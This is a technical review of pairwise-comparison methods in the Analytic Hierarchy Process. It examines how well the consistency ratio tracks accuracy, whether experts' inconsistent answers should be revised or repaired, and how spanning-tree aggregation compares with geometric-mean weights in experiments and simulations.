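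One experiment with students did use the CR to sort judges of area. In *Using a new parsimonious AHP methodology combined with the Choquet integral* (2017), some students estimated the areas of ten figures directly and then compared five of them in pairs, which gave the analysts a way to correct the direct estimates. Others made all 45 comparisons among the ten figures. To weed out careless answers, the analysts recalculated the errors using only matrices with a CR below 0.10. The corrected direct estimates then had the smallest mean squared error, although they needed far fewer comparisons. Using the CR as a test of care is reasonable here, because everybody could see the figures and carelessness was the main thing that could go wrong. (Kadenko and Tsyganok's test with coloured figures had another aim, which was to compare aggregation methods.)

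### What else changes the consistency ratio

The rainfall result is a reason not to compare CRs from different tasks, and there is separate evidence that the task itself changes the CR. In *Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices* (2010), Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues had 227 business and economics students in Budapest compare countries on an imaginary map by size, and summer houses by how much they liked them. Each student did both tasks, with four, six or eight objects. Different groups answered the questions in sequential order, in random order, or in a balanced order that keeps questions about the same object as far apart as possible.

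| | 4 objects | 6 objects | 8 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer houses, average CR | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.126 |
| Countries, average CR | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Summer houses, average Koczkodaj index | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Countries, average Koczkodaj index | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The order of the questions made no difference, but the type of task did. The average CR was nine to thirteen times higher for houses than for countries, and differences between people cannot explain this because the same students did both tasks. If the errors were random, an average CR of 0.007 with four countries would mean that a typical answer was off by a factor of about 1.2. For four houses, the factor would be about 1.8.

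With eight countries, Koczkodaj's index averages well above the customary limit of one third, although the average CR is tiny. The index is the inconsistency of the worst triad, and eight objects have 56 triads, compared with four for four objects. Some of its rise with matrix size is therefore automatic.

Only 38 of the 454 matrices had circular triads. Of these, 34 came from the houses and 30 had eight objects. Ten of the 38 had a CR below 0.10, including one with five circular triads, so some students who did not order the houses consistently would have passed the usual limit.

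The experiment by Bozóki and colleagues doesn't quite establish their conclusion that people are more consistent about facts than about preferences, because the tasks also differed in other ways. The students could see the countries' sizes on a screen. They could say one country was 1.3 times as large as another, while for the houses they also had Saaty's scale in front of them, which encourages larger steps. If the countries were close in size, the numbers would be small and would leave less room for contradiction. The rank order also settled much sooner for the countries. With six objects, the order after the first five answers had an average rank correlation with the final order of 0.99 for countries and 0.82 for houses.

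The evidence on matrix size is mixed. Bozóki and colleagues found that the CR rose with the number of objects in both tasks, but Mazurek and Perzina (2017), in *On the Inconsistency of Pairwise Comparisons*, found no effect. In their experiment, people who knew the AHP compared three to seven objects without being told what the study was about. Only 3% of the matrices were perfectly consistent, and 36% had a CR above 0.10.

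The two results conflict less than they seem to. A given CR corresponds to nearly the same typical error whatever the number of objects, so we should expect a flat CR from people who don't get worse as the task gets longer. Mazurek and Perzina suggest instead that the redundant comparisons correct inconsistent judgements, but a flat CR doesn't need that explanation. In Budapest, the CR for houses rose only from 0.091 to 0.103 between four and six objects, a change that a modest experiment could easily miss. The bigger rise came at eight objects, which Mazurek and Perzina did not test. For houses, the rise from four to eight objects corresponds to a typical error about a fifth larger, as one might expect when people answer 28 questions instead of six.

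The form of the answer also affects consistency. In *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues asked 120 architecture students in Naples to choose a university using four criteria. One group of 30 gave ratios of any size, another gave ratios on Saaty's scale, a third gave differences, and a fourth gave degrees of preference between 0 and 1. The researchers converted the answers to a common measure of inconsistency and found that the group that gave differences was the least consistent.

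These effects make it risky to compare CRs across tasks. If one expert has a CR of 0.02 on a question about land areas and another has 0.12 on a question about the importance of criteria, the difference may come entirely from the questions. Even if it comes partly from the experts, the rainfall task shows that a lower CR does not always come with better weights. Comparing CRs is much safer when experts answer the same questions, in the same format, about the same number of objects, as in the comparisons behind the distance and probability results.

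A fixed limit such as 0.10 has the same problem. Students comparing countries almost always stayed within it, but when the same students compared six or eight houses, their average CR was above it. An analyst who wants to use the CR to find careless people would do better to look for those who are unusually inconsistent for that task than to apply one limit to every task.

### Students, cities and shapes

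Most of the judges in these experiments were students. This matters most for the rainfall task, where the obvious explanation for the errors is that the students didn't know the answer. A climatologist would presumably have done much better. The task shows that judges can be consistent without knowing the answer, but we can't infer from it how many of the experts whom analysts consult are consistent without knowing the answer. Experts know more than students, but they also get harder questions.

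The choice of quantities has the opposite effect. Distances and areas are physical and one-dimensional, and people have been correcting their estimates of them since childhood. A weight for "reputation" or "long-term risk" is different, and an expert who has been wrong about it for twenty years may never have found out. Experimenters can use only questions with known answers, and people have had some feedback on many of these. The correlations of 0.69 and 0.45 may therefore be too optimistic for the questions that the AHP is mainly used for.

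The same correlations are probably too low, because with only five objects a person's CR is a noisy measure of the typical size of their errors. With more objects, CR should track accuracy more closely in a familiar task, provided that people don't tire.

Wedley's result also rests on only three tasks, one of them unfamiliar. Bozóki and colleagues had far more matrices, but they studied consistency and did not report how close the students came to the true areas of the countries. They also do not claim that their sample was representative or that the students had a financial reason to answer well. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle most of this, in which experts answer many questions in their own field, some familiar and some not, and their answers are later checked against the true ones.

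## Asking experts to revise inconsistent answers

When a matrix fails the consistency limit, the analyst usually returns it to the expert or leaves it out. Both practices reflect Bose's view that consistency is "imperative" if the weights are to reflect what people prefer. *On the Invalidity of Fuzzifying Numerical Judgments in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty and Tran, 2007) describes how a matrix should be returned. The analyst finds the answer that fits the weights worst, works out which values would make the matrix more consistent, and asks whether the expert finds any of them plausible. If the expert says no, the analyst moves to the next worst answer. If the expert will not change anything, Saaty and Tran would postpone the decision until somebody understands the objects better. Expert Choice is less strict and allows a CR of 0.20 or even 0.30 in some circumstances.

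The argument for asking experts to revise contradictory answers is that the contradictions often come from slips, misread questions or lapses of attention. In *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, Ishizaka and Siraj (2020) give a matrix of five objects in which the expert says that b is twice a, b equals e, and a is four times e. The first two answers imply that a is half of e. Ishizaka and Siraj doubt that anybody holds all three views at once, and an expert who meant 1/4 but clicked on the wrong side of the scale would want to know. The matrix has a CR of 0.07, which is within the usual limit, but replacing the 4 with 1/4 changes the ranking. The original weights put a ahead of b, while the new ones put b first and a third.

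Asking experts to revise their answers can help because they may add new information by rereading the question or thinking about the objects again. Without new information, a revision only adjusts the answers the analyst already has.

### How the revisions come about

Some programs wait until the matrix is complete before asking for revisions. *Using Consistency-driven Pairwise Comparisons in Knowledge-based Systems* (Koczkodaj, Herman and Orlowski, 1997) describes software that highlights the most inconsistent triad and lets the expert decide which of its three answers to change, if any. The process repeats until no triad exceeds the limit of one third on Koczkodaj's index.

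Other methods check answers while the expert is still giving them. The algorithm by Ishizaka and Siraj, which improves on one that Ishizaka published with Lusti in 2004, treats the first n − 1 linked answers as independent and accepts them without comment. The earlier answers imply a value for each later one. Suppose the expert has said that A is twice B and six times C, which implies that B is three times C, and then enters 5 for B against C. With a tolerance of 20%, the program accepts a 5 only if the implied value lies between 4 and 6, so it flags the answer. It suggests either replacing the 5 with 3 or keeping it and changing an earlier answer, for example by raising A against C from 6 to 8. *Enhancing consistency of AHP-based expert judgements* describes a newer tool that also works with experts in real time and suggests small adjustments. Its users were 21 senior officials involved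 in international border negotiations.

A third kind of program alters the entries until the matrix passes the consistency test, without consulting the expert. Saaty and Tran object strongly to this and quote a letter from Patrick Harker, another AHP researcher, who thought that nobody could sensibly consider changing all the judgements at once. But Ishizaka and Siraj see a danger in consultation too, since an expert may change an answer only because of pressure from the software.

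### One contradiction, three possible mistakes

Koczkodaj and colleagues work through a triad in which A is twice B, B is three times C, and A is five times C. The first two answers imply that A is six times C. They point out that there is no prior reason to trust those two answers more than the third. Changing any one of the three can make the triad consistent.

| Change | A:B | B:C | A:C | Weights of A, B and C |
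|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.582, 0.309, 0.109 |
| A against C | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 |
| B against C | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.588, 0.294, 0.118 |
| A against B | 1.67 | 3 | 5 | 0.556, 0.333, 0.111 |

They change B against C, calling the choice arbitrary and saying that such a choice normally depends on gathering more knowledge. The triad's index is only 0.17, so by their own limit it needed no repair. If the true ratios are 6:3:1, the expert's only mistake was giving 5 instead of 6 for A against C. The revision leaves that mistake in place and adds another by moving B against C from the correct 3 to 2.5, yet the CR falls to zero.

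Suppose one of the three answers is wrong by a factor whose logarithm is e, and let the error in the weights be the sum of the squared log errors in their three ratios. If the expert leaves the contradiction alone, the geometric-mean weights spread the error across the ratios, and the sum is ⅔e². Correcting the wrong answer brings the sum to 0, but changing one of the right answers to fit the other two brings it to 2e². If the expert picks the wrong answer with probability p, the expected sum after a revision is 2(1 − p)e², which is less than ⅔e² only when p is above two thirds. A program that picks one of the three at random has p = ⅓, so on average it doubles the sum compared with leaving the answers alone.

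A wrong answer is easier to find in a larger matrix. If exactly one answer is wrong, its misfit with the geometric-mean weights, measured in logarithms, is n − 2 times the next largest. With three objects this ratio is 1, so the misfits cannot show which answer is wrong. With four it is 2. In the earlier matrix where the expert understated A against D, that answer has a misfit of a factor of 2 and the next largest is a factor of 1.41, so Saaty and Tran's procedure would correctly pick out the mistake. This is an argument for including surplus questions and for asking the expert to reconsider answers.

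Revision fails when the answer that disagrees with the others is the correct one. An expert comparing the same four objects, with true weights of 8:4:2:1, might overrate D by a factor of four against B and C but judge A against D correctly. The comparisons through B and through C then both imply that A has twice the weight of D, so the correct answer of 8 looks like the mistake. If the expert changes it to 2, the matrix becomes perfectly consistent, but D's weight rises from 0.14 to 0.22, further from its true value of 0.07. Both the procedure that flags the worst triad and the one that flags the worst answer would lead the expert to make this change, because both in effect treat the majority of the answers as correct.

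### Repairs without the expert

The gentlest automatic repair, for which Koczkodaj and colleagues give a calculation, replaces a matrix with the nearest consistent one, measuring distance in logarithms. In terms of the earlier split, the repair removes the cycles and keeps the shift. The answers 2, 3 and 5 become 1.88, 2.82 and 5.31, which reduces the CR to 0 and leaves the geometric-mean weights unchanged.

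Other repairs do change the weights, and Saaty and Tran report several cases where the weights moved further from the true values. They criticize "fuzzy" AHP, in which each answer may vary within a range and a program searches the ranges for a more consistent matrix. They tested it on three sets of judgements about quantities with known values: Americans' consumption of seven drinks, the protein content of seven foods, and the areas of five shapes. The errors below are the average absolute differences between the weights they report and the true shares.

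| | Inconsistency before | Inconsistency after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Protein | 0.028 | 0.018 | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Shapes, narrower ranges | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.4 points | 3.7 points |
| Shapes, wider ranges | 0.63 | 0.36 | 3.4 points | 4.9 points |

The weights got worse every time, and for the shapes they got worse as the matrix became more consistent. But Saaty and Tran chose the examples to argue against fuzzy methods, and the first two matrices were already so consistent that there was little to repair.

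A constructed example shows that a more consistent matrix can be less accurate. The true values are 12, 6, 1.33 and 1, so the ratio of the first to the last exceeds the scale's maximum of 9. A perfectly consistent matrix within the scale gives the last two objects the same weight, whereas a matrix with a CR of about 0.06 gives the true weights exactly, because its errors form a pure cycle.

In *Consistency in the Context of AHP*, Agapie (2014) applied two repair methods to the matrices of a hundred students who had compared the areas of five figures. One method made each matrix perfectly consistent. She reports that the repairs brought the weights closer to the true values in only about half of the matrices, as one would expect if the direction of the change were random. The result is preliminary, and she shows the details for only three students.

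Simulations by Hurley and Finan (1997) provide some evidence on the other side. They indicated that an analyst can make the result more reliable by artificially lowering a CR that is already below 0.10. The simulations assumed an expert whose answers are unbiased, which excludes shared false beliefs, but the result is still a little surprising. If the log errors are independent and normal with equal variance, no unbiased method using the same answers can beat the geometric-mean weights, so a mechanical repair cannot improve on them. The gain probably comes from the eigenvector method or from a few extreme answers, whose influence a repair would reduce much as robust regression does. Gaul and Gastes (2012), however, argue in *A note on consistency improvements of AHP paired comparison data* that adjusting for consistency does not necessarily help to produce acceptable weights.

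### Cars and cities

In *Are inconsistent decisions better?* (Linares, 2009), eighteen graduate students compared five compact cars, both overall and on looks alone. An algorithm then removed the intransitivities from their answers and produced a new ranking. According to Cavallo and colleagues' summary, most of the students said in a questionnaire that the new results did not represent their preferences better than the original ones. Linares concluded that removing intransitivities may not be worth the effort.

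The experiment is small, and the algorithm changed the answers without the students' input, which Saaty advised against. Linares suggested repeating it with the decision-maker taking part. Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014), in *Experimental Evaluation of the Effectiveness of an Interactive Inconsistency Correction*, did so with 31 people, and Ishizaka and Antoniades, in *Are inconsistent decision better?*, report the results for 62. Each person compared five ways of getting from Portsmouth to Gatwick airport, which is a matter of taste, and the closeness of five British cities to Portsmouth, which can be measured. If the CR was too high, the program showed the person their most inconsistent answer and let them change it, then went on to the next, until the CR fell below 0.10 or the person had considered every answer. A separate algorithm corrected the same matrix automatically.

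For the cities, the average error of the weights was 4.7 percentage points without repair, 4.5 after the interactive revision and 7.0 after the automatic one. The automatic repair pulled the weights toward equality. Southampton, the nearest city, should have had a weight of 0.47, but the automatic repair lowered its average weight from 0.42 to 0.34. Of the 31 people in that comparison, 18 had original weights that were closest to the truth, 6 had interactive weights that were closest, and 7 had automatic weights that were closest. Every matrix that people revised became more consistent, but accuracy hardly changed.

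For the journey to the airport, the participants saw the three rankings without knowing where each came from and picked the one that represented their views best. Thirteen chose the interactive ranking, 14 the automatic one and 12 the original. This near-even split is weak evidence against revision, because the three sets of weights were often close and people may have been unable to tell them apart. On average, the weights for the train, coach, taxi and shared car differed by no more than about 0.02 between methods.

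Language models can also be asked to revise inconsistent comparisons. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model compare grading criteria again whenever the CR was too high. The resulting scores agreed with recorded preferences 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points more often on five of six benchmarks, with no change on the sixth.

### When there is no fact to get right

A revision of the city comparisons is good if it brings the weights closer to the distances. The cars and the journey have no distances to check against, so "accuracy" has to be defined differently for them or dropped.

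An inconsistent answer about a preference can still be called a mistake if the person has a settled preference and reports it imperfectly. The preference then takes the place of the true weights, and the same reasoning about slips applies. A buyer who clicked on the wrong side of the scale has misreported their own preference, and pointing this out helps. The difference is that only the buyer can check the correction, so an algorithm should not overrule them.

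Often, though, a person may not have a settled preference yet, as Greco and colleagues suggest of the car buyer. Revising the answers then creates a preference. This can be useful, since people have to choose a car and may be glad of the help, but the analyst should not describe the new weights as a better measurement of a preference the person already had.

An experiment reported in *Does AHP help us make a choice?* suggests that the procedure does influence people. Participants ranked the options at the start, after making their comparisons, and again after seeing the AHP's ranking. Each person's rankings were similar throughout, but the AHP ranking helped people to reformulate their choices. This also weakens Linares's test. If people adjust their views to the output, the procedure itself causes some of their agreement with it, which makes his students' refusal to agree more striking.

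### What a repaired consistency ratio is worth

A CR is informative because the surplus answers could have contradicted the others. An expert who answers 21 questions about seven objects without help and ends with a CR of 0.03 has passed 15 independent checks, provided the expert did not calculate later answers from earlier ones. An expert who starts at 0.35 and reaches 0.03 after software points out the inconsistent answers has not passed 15 independent checks, because an answer changed merely to match the rest is no longer a check on them. The two final matrices have the same CR, although the second expert's original answers suggested much larger errors.

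The revision may still have been worth making if the expert found real slips, but the evidence for the improvement is what the expert noticed, such as a misread question. The lower CR adds little to it. Experts can also lower the CR without noticing any mistake, by moving their answers closer to 1. Koczkodaj and colleagues are suspicious of very low values for a similar reason. They welcome some inconsistency as a sign that nobody has doctored the data, and warn that a tiny index may mean that somebody hastily entered artificial answers.

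Some procedures intervene while the expert is still entering answers. Ishizaka and Siraj used simulation to set the tolerances for theirs. They drew the n − 1 independent answers at random and let the remaining answers differ from the implied values by up to a given percentage. Three quarters of the matrices had a CR below 0.10 when that percentage was 63% for three objects, 57% for five and 55% for nine. So a respondent who knows nothing about five objects, answers the first four questions at random and stays within the tolerance for the other six will pass the usual limit about three times in four. Fewer than 2% of Wedley's random matrices for five objects passed without the program.

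The tolerance keeps local contradictions out of the matrix, so the CR of the finished matrix mostly reflects the tolerance that the programmer chose. In the extreme case, a program that asks only n − 1 questions and fills in the rest always reports a CR of 0.

Excluding inconsistent matrices avoids part of the problem, because the remaining matrices contain the experts' original answers. Their CRs still slightly overstate the experts' consistency, since some matrices passed by luck. An analyst who prefers revision can keep both the first and final versions of every matrix and use the first CR to judge how carefully the expert answered. If a program warns experts during entry, the analyst can do this only if the program also records the answers the expert first entered.

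## Measuring how well an aggregation method works

Errors in the weights can come from the expert's answers or from the method that turns those answers into weights. If an expert compares seven shapes and the weights are wrong by 13% on average, that percentage alone does not show which caused the error.

According to Kadenko and Tsyganok, a second method that has a 12% error on the same answers is not necessarily better. They think an expert who compares shapes forms a private idea of their sizes, and that the weights are accurate mainly when that idea is.

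As described earlier, an expert's errors can be split into a shift and cycles. Geometric-mean weights are wrong by the shift, which cannot be detected from the matrix. Any other method that returns the right weights for a consistent matrix can give different weights only when the comparisons contradict each other. Whether those weights are closer to the truth depends on the shift, which varies between experts, so the same method can be more accurate than the geometric mean for one expert and less accurate for another.

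Kadenko and Tsyganok accept real data for comparing procedures that ask the expert different questions. Ukrainian researchers had earlier ranked about twenty such procedures by accuracy, duration and consistency, using seven coloured figures whose true proportions only the organisers knew. The procedures produced different answers, and the quality of those answers was part of what the researchers wanted to compare. Methods that start from the same matrix, as Kadenko and Tsyganok's own two do, are harder to compare with real data.

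### Averaging over spanning trees

Both of their methods start from spanning trees. A spanning tree is a set of n − 1 comparisons that links all n objects and so determines one set of weights. A complete matrix contains n^(n−2) spanning trees, or 16 for four objects and 16,807 for seven. The combinatorial method, which Tsyganok proposed in 2000, computes the weights for every tree and takes their geometric mean.

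For example, the earlier matrix has one wrong answer, 2 instead of 8 for A against D. Each answer appears in half of the 16 trees, so eight trees avoid the mistake and give exactly the true weights. The other eight give A twice the weight of D. The geometric mean of the 16 ratios of A to D, eight 8s and eight 2s, is 4, which is also the ratio that the geometric-mean method gives.

The results agree because, on a logarithmic scale, the average over the trees for the ratio of i to j is a sum in which every answer has a fixed coefficient determined by symmetry.

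- The direct answer a_ij has the coefficient 2/n, because that is the share of trees that contain it.
- An answer about two other objects has the coefficient zero, since otherwise swapping the names of those two objects would change the result.
- The answers a_ik and a_kj, which link i to j through k, have the same coefficient x for every k.

Because the trees reproduce a consistent matrix exactly, 2/n + (n − 2)x must equal 1, so x = 1/n. The coefficients 2/n and 1/n are the same as those of the geometric-mean method.

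Lundy, Siraj and Greco proved the equivalence for complete matrices in 2017. Bozóki and Tsyganok (2017), in *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean*, extended it to matrices with missing answers, where the average over the trees equals the weights that best fit the available answers by least squares on logarithms. They also point out that the same calculation gives the voltages in an electric circuit whose resistors are all equal. Because of the equivalence, an analyst can solve one system of linear equations instead of averaging over every tree, of which there are 100 million for ten objects. The plain average can also be calculated from only the n trees that compare everything with a single object, because their geometric mean is the same.

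### Weighting the trees by fit

Kadenko and Tsyganok's modified method gives the trees unequal influence. The software rebuilds a full consistent matrix from each tree and compares it with the expert's own matrix. For each pair of objects it takes the factor by which the two entries differ, and it multiplies these factors over all pairs to get a number P. The tree's rating is then

1 / ln(P + e − 1)

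A tree that reproduces the expert's matrix exactly has P = 1 and a rating of 1. The rating falls to 0.22 when P is 100 and to 0.11 when P is 10,000. The logarithm makes the rating fall slowly, so no tree is excluded entirely. The full formula also multiplies the rating by the expert's assumed competence and by a measure of how finely graded the answer scales are.

When there are several experts, the software compares every tree with every expert's matrix. A tree scores well if it fits the answers of the expert it came from, which rewards consistency, and those of the other experts, which rewards compatibility. *An update on combinatorial method for aggregation of expert judgments in AHP* (Kadenko, Tsyganok and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three equally competent experts and four objects. Each expert's matrix has 16 trees, so the software compares 48 trees with three matrices, making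 144 comparisons. The first three rows below show the geometric-mean weights of each expert's own matrix.

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.526 | 0.294 | 0.130 | 0.050 |
| Expert 2 | 0.710 | 0.151 | 0.088 | 0.052 |
| Expert 3 | 0.518 | 0.306 | 0.126 | 0.050 |
| Plain average of all trees | 0.590 | 0.244 | 0.114 | 0.052 |
| Modified average | 0.564 | 0.263 | 0.121 | 0.052 |

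The difference comes from Expert 2, who judges the first object to be 7.5 times the second, while the other two experts judge it to be twice the second. Expert 2 also judges the second object to be 3.5 times the fourth. Together these answers imply that the first is about 26 times the fourth, but Expert 2's direct answer is 8.5. Trees that contain the 7.5 fit Expert 2's own matrix badly and the other experts' matrices worse, so they lose influence. The first object's weight falls from 0.590 to 0.564, more than a third of the way to 0.522, the value without Expert 2.

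Kadenko and Tsyganok think the modified result better reflects the experts' competence. Their example cannot show this, because nobody knows the true weights. If only Expert 2 understands the objects, the modification made the result worse.

### The test on coloured figures

To see which method was closer to the truth, Kadenko and Tsyganok used seven figures with different numbers of coloured pixels. They had 18 sessions in which people compared the figures in pairs. They combined the sessions into all 816 possible groups of three and calculated the average relative error of the seven weights for each group.

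| | Plain average | Modified average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error over all groups | 12.7% | 13.0% |
| Best group | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Worst group | 38.0% | 38.4% |

The plain method was slightly better on all three measures, but the modified method did better in some individual sessions and groups, and Kadenko and Tsyganok drew no conclusion about which was better. The 816 groups provide much less evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from the same 18 sets of answers, and each session belongs to 136 groups. A difference of 0.3 percentage points could easily disappear with another 18 sets. The table shows that the choice of respondents affects the error far more than the choice of averaging method. The error differs by about 36 points between the best and worst groups, roughly a hundred times the difference between the methods.

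The modified method tended to perform better when accurate comparisons outnumbered inaccurate ones. A consistent but inaccurate majority made its result less accurate, because the trees that fitted the majority received the high ratings.

Two versions of the four-object matrix reproduce both effects for a single expert. In the first, the expert's only mistake is in comparing A with D. In the second, which comes from the discussion of revisions, the expert overrates D by a factor of four against both B and C, so the correct answer for A against D looks like the mistake.

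| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| One mistake, plain | 0.433 | 0.306 | 0.153 | 0.108 |
| One mistake, modified | 0.461 | 0.296 | 0.148 | 0.095 |
| Two mistakes that agree, plain | 0.562 | 0.199 | 0.099 | 0.140 |
| Two mistakes that agree, modified | 0.529 | 0.206 | 0.103 | 0.161 |

With one mistake, the trees that contain it fit the rest of the matrix badly. Their share of the influence falls from 50% to 36%, and all four weights improve. With two mistakes that agree, the trees containing the correct answer lose influence instead. D's weight, already twice what it should be, moves further from the correct value. The average relative error rises from 42% to 47%, although the other three weights improve a little. The modification therefore works like a vote among the answers, and it helps when the majority is right.

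Kadenko and Tsyganok went too far in concluding that real answers cannot show which method is more efficient, since the result depends on the accuracy of the answers. Both methods received the same answers, so any difference between their errors comes from the methods. With several hundred independent experts, the average difference would show which method works better with the mistakes such people make, though no test can show which is better for every possible kind of mistake. Eighteen sessions were too few to detect a small difference, but more sessions would solve that problem.

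### The test on simulated errors

They turned instead to simulation. As in the simulations described earlier, the researcher disturbs a consistent matrix built from known true weights w_i, here by raising or lowering each answer by up to δ percent. The method under test turns the disturbed matrix into weights w′_i, and the result is the largest relative error of any weight:

Δ = max_i |w′_i − w_i| / w_i × 100%

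For each δ, the researcher looks for the pattern of errors that makes Δ as large as possible. If every answer moves by the full δ, there are 1,024 patterns for five objects and 2,097,152 for seven, so the researcher uses a genetic algorithm, as for the limits derived from a tolerated error. Repeating the search for many values of δ gives a curve, Δ(δ). Kadenko and Tsyganok call one method more efficient than another if its curve is lower. They drew these curves for several sets of true weights, including equal weights, arithmetic and geometric progressions, and weights at the extremes of the scale.

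*Investigation of the aggregation effectiveness of expert estimates* (Tsyganok, 2010) compared the weighted version of the combinatorial method with several other methods. The weighted version had smaller deviations than the geometric-mean method. Since the geometric mean equals the unweighted average over trees, Kadenko and Tsyganok infer that weighting the trees improves the method.

The simulation has only one expert, although Kadenko and Tsyganok recommend the method for groups. It therefore tests the rating for consistency but not the rating for compatibility, and no simulation supports their conclusion that users should trust compatible estimates more.

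Most of the simulated answers were also on an additive scale, where the expert states by how much one object exceeds another. Kadenko and Tsyganok expect the results to carry over to ratios, because a logarithm turns ratios into differences without changing their order. But the sizes of the errors do change, because the formula makes each error a percentage of the correct answer. On an additive scale, the difference between two equal objects is zero, so the simulated expert always judges them correctly and makes the largest mistakes about the objects that are furthest apart. On a ratio scale with δ at 20%, the same expert may judge one of two equal objects to be 1.2 times the other.

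This may partly explain why the weighted version performed better. When some comparisons are much less reliable than others, a good method should give the less reliable ones less influence, and trees that include them tend to fit badly. The advantage may disappear if all comparisons are about equally reliable.

### Worst case and average case

Δ(δ) is determined by the most harmful pattern of errors, however unlikely that pattern is. For geometric-mean weights, the coefficients derived above show that if every answer is off by a factor of at most f, the ratio of two weights can be off by a factor of up to f^(2(n−1)/n). For seven objects and f = 1.2, this is 1.37.

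An error that large requires all 11 answers that involve either object to err in favour of the same one. If each answer is as likely to be too high as too low, all 11 err in favour of a given object in one of every 2,048 matrices on average. The table compares the geometric mean with using only the direct comparison and ignoring the other twenty answers. It assumes that every answer is wrong by exactly a factor of 1.2, in a random direction, and uses the root mean square of the log error as the typical error.

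| | Largest possible error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer only | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Geometric mean of all 21 answers | 1.37 | 1.10 |

By the worst-case standard, asking the twenty other questions made this ratio less reliable. By the average standard, it halved the error. (Averaging does help with the worst case in one respect, since weights from a single column of the matrix can put the ratio of two other objects off by a factor of 1.44.)

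Kadenko, Tsyganok and colleagues later proposed leaving out some of the trees, again with the worst case in mind. In *Improvement of Pair-wise Comparison Methods Based on Graph Theory Concepts*, they argue that errors build up along a tree. If each answer may be off by δ, two objects that are k comparisons apart may end up off by about kδ, so trees in which every object is a short distance from every other are safer. Six objects have 1,296 trees, but only 216 of them have no two objects more than three comparisons apart. Averaging those 216 gave nearly the same weights as averaging all 1,296, which usefully reduces the computation in the modified method. If the errors are independent, though, the typical error grows only with the square root of k, because some of the errors cancel.

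A worst-case standard makes sense if a single bad result would be a disaster or if errors tend to go in the same direction. Someone with a false belief about an object errs that way every time. But these errors create no contradictions, so every tree gives the same wrong weights, and the plain and modified methods return the same result.

### What least squares already achieves

There is a more general reason to doubt that weighting the trees helps on average. *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* writes the logarithms of the answers as a linear regression whose unknowns are the logarithms of the weights. The geometric-mean weights are the least-squares solution. The Gauss–Markov theorem, as given in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), then applies under the log-error model of the earlier section. If the errors average zero, have the same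 variance and are uncorrelated, least squares has the smallest variance of all linear unbiased methods.

The modified method is not linear, because the ratings depend on the answers, so the theorem does not rule out that it is more accurate than least squares. But the method is unbiased on the logarithmic scale if the errors are symmetric and all answers use the same scale. Reversing the direction of every error leaves the ratings unchanged and reverses the errors in the weights, so the errors in the weights average to zero. If the errors are also normally distributed, no unbiased method can be more accurate than least squares, so mechanical repairs cannot help either. With a single expert whose errors meet these conditions, the modified method is therefore no more accurate on average than the plain one.

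Csató's *A characterization of the Logarithmic Least Squares Method* (2017) expresses the same conflict algebraically. It proves that only the geometric-mean method both returns the right weights for every consistent matrix and never changes its weights when a cycle is added to three of the answers. Any other method that is right for every consistent matrix, including the modified method, must therefore sometimes change its weights in response to a pure cycle. This can improve accuracy only if the cycles carry information about the shift, and they carry none when the errors are independent and normal with equal variance.

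If an expert is mostly careful but occasionally makes a large slip, the contradictions point to the slip, as they did in the matrix with one mistake. Giving less influence to the trees that contain the slip then brings the weights closer to the truth. Used this way, weighting the trees is a kind of robust regression, which Moss recommends for the same purpose, as do Laininen and Hämäläinen. If the slips agree with one another, weighting the trees moves the weights further from the truth. For three objects and one expert, it has no effect, because each of the three trees disagrees with exactly one answer, and by the same factor.

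Which of the two methods is better therefore depends on the errors, so one can be called "more efficient" only for a particular kind of error. Kadenko and colleagues (2021) concede that their comparisons do not show the modified method to be more accurate on all possible sets of judgements.

### Which pairs to compare

The recent paper *Stability of Ranking-dependent Pair-wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* applies the same measure to choosing which comparisons an expert should make when there is no time for all of them. Its results depend on the assumed errors. The expert first ranks seven objects roughly, and the analyst then chooses 11 of the 21 pairs in one of three ways. The best-worst pattern compares every object with the best and the worst, and the top-two pattern compares every object with the best and the second best. The maximum-difference pattern begins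 with the two objects furthest apart in the ranking and works inward.

In their paper, Tsyganok, Kadenko and Andriichuk made the simulated errors depend on the distance between the two objects in the ranking. The error patterns range from equally large errors for all pairs to errors that shrink with distance, from ε for two neighbours to ε/6 for the best against the worst of seven objects. The table shows the pattern with the smallest Δ for two sets of true weights.

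| Do errors shrink with distance in the ranking? | Weights 9, 5, 2.1, 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 1 | Weights 4, 3.4, 3, 3, 2.7, 2.5, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No | Top two | Top two |
| Moderately | Top two | Maximum difference |
| Strongly | Maximum difference | Maximum difference |

Kadenko and Tsyganok favour the maximum-difference pattern, but its advantage comes largely from the assumed error formula. The pattern avoids pairs of neighbours, and under the strongest version of the formula its 11 answers have an average error of 0.29ε, compared with 0.43ε for each of the other two patterns. Its lower Δ therefore partly reflects more accurate answers from the simulated expert, not efficiency in Kadenko and Tsyganok's own sense. Kadenko, Andriichuk and Homeniuk, in a 2024 forerunner, likewise report that the errors in the weights became several times smaller under such a formula, as expected when it divides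 most of the errors in the answers by between two and six.

The best-worst and top-two patterns both compare two reference objects with all the others. With equal errors, they differ only in which objects serve as references, and they have the same worst case on a logarithmic scale. The top-two pattern's advantage must therefore come from rescaling the weights to sum to 1, because the heaviest objects dominate that sum and the top-two pattern measures them best.

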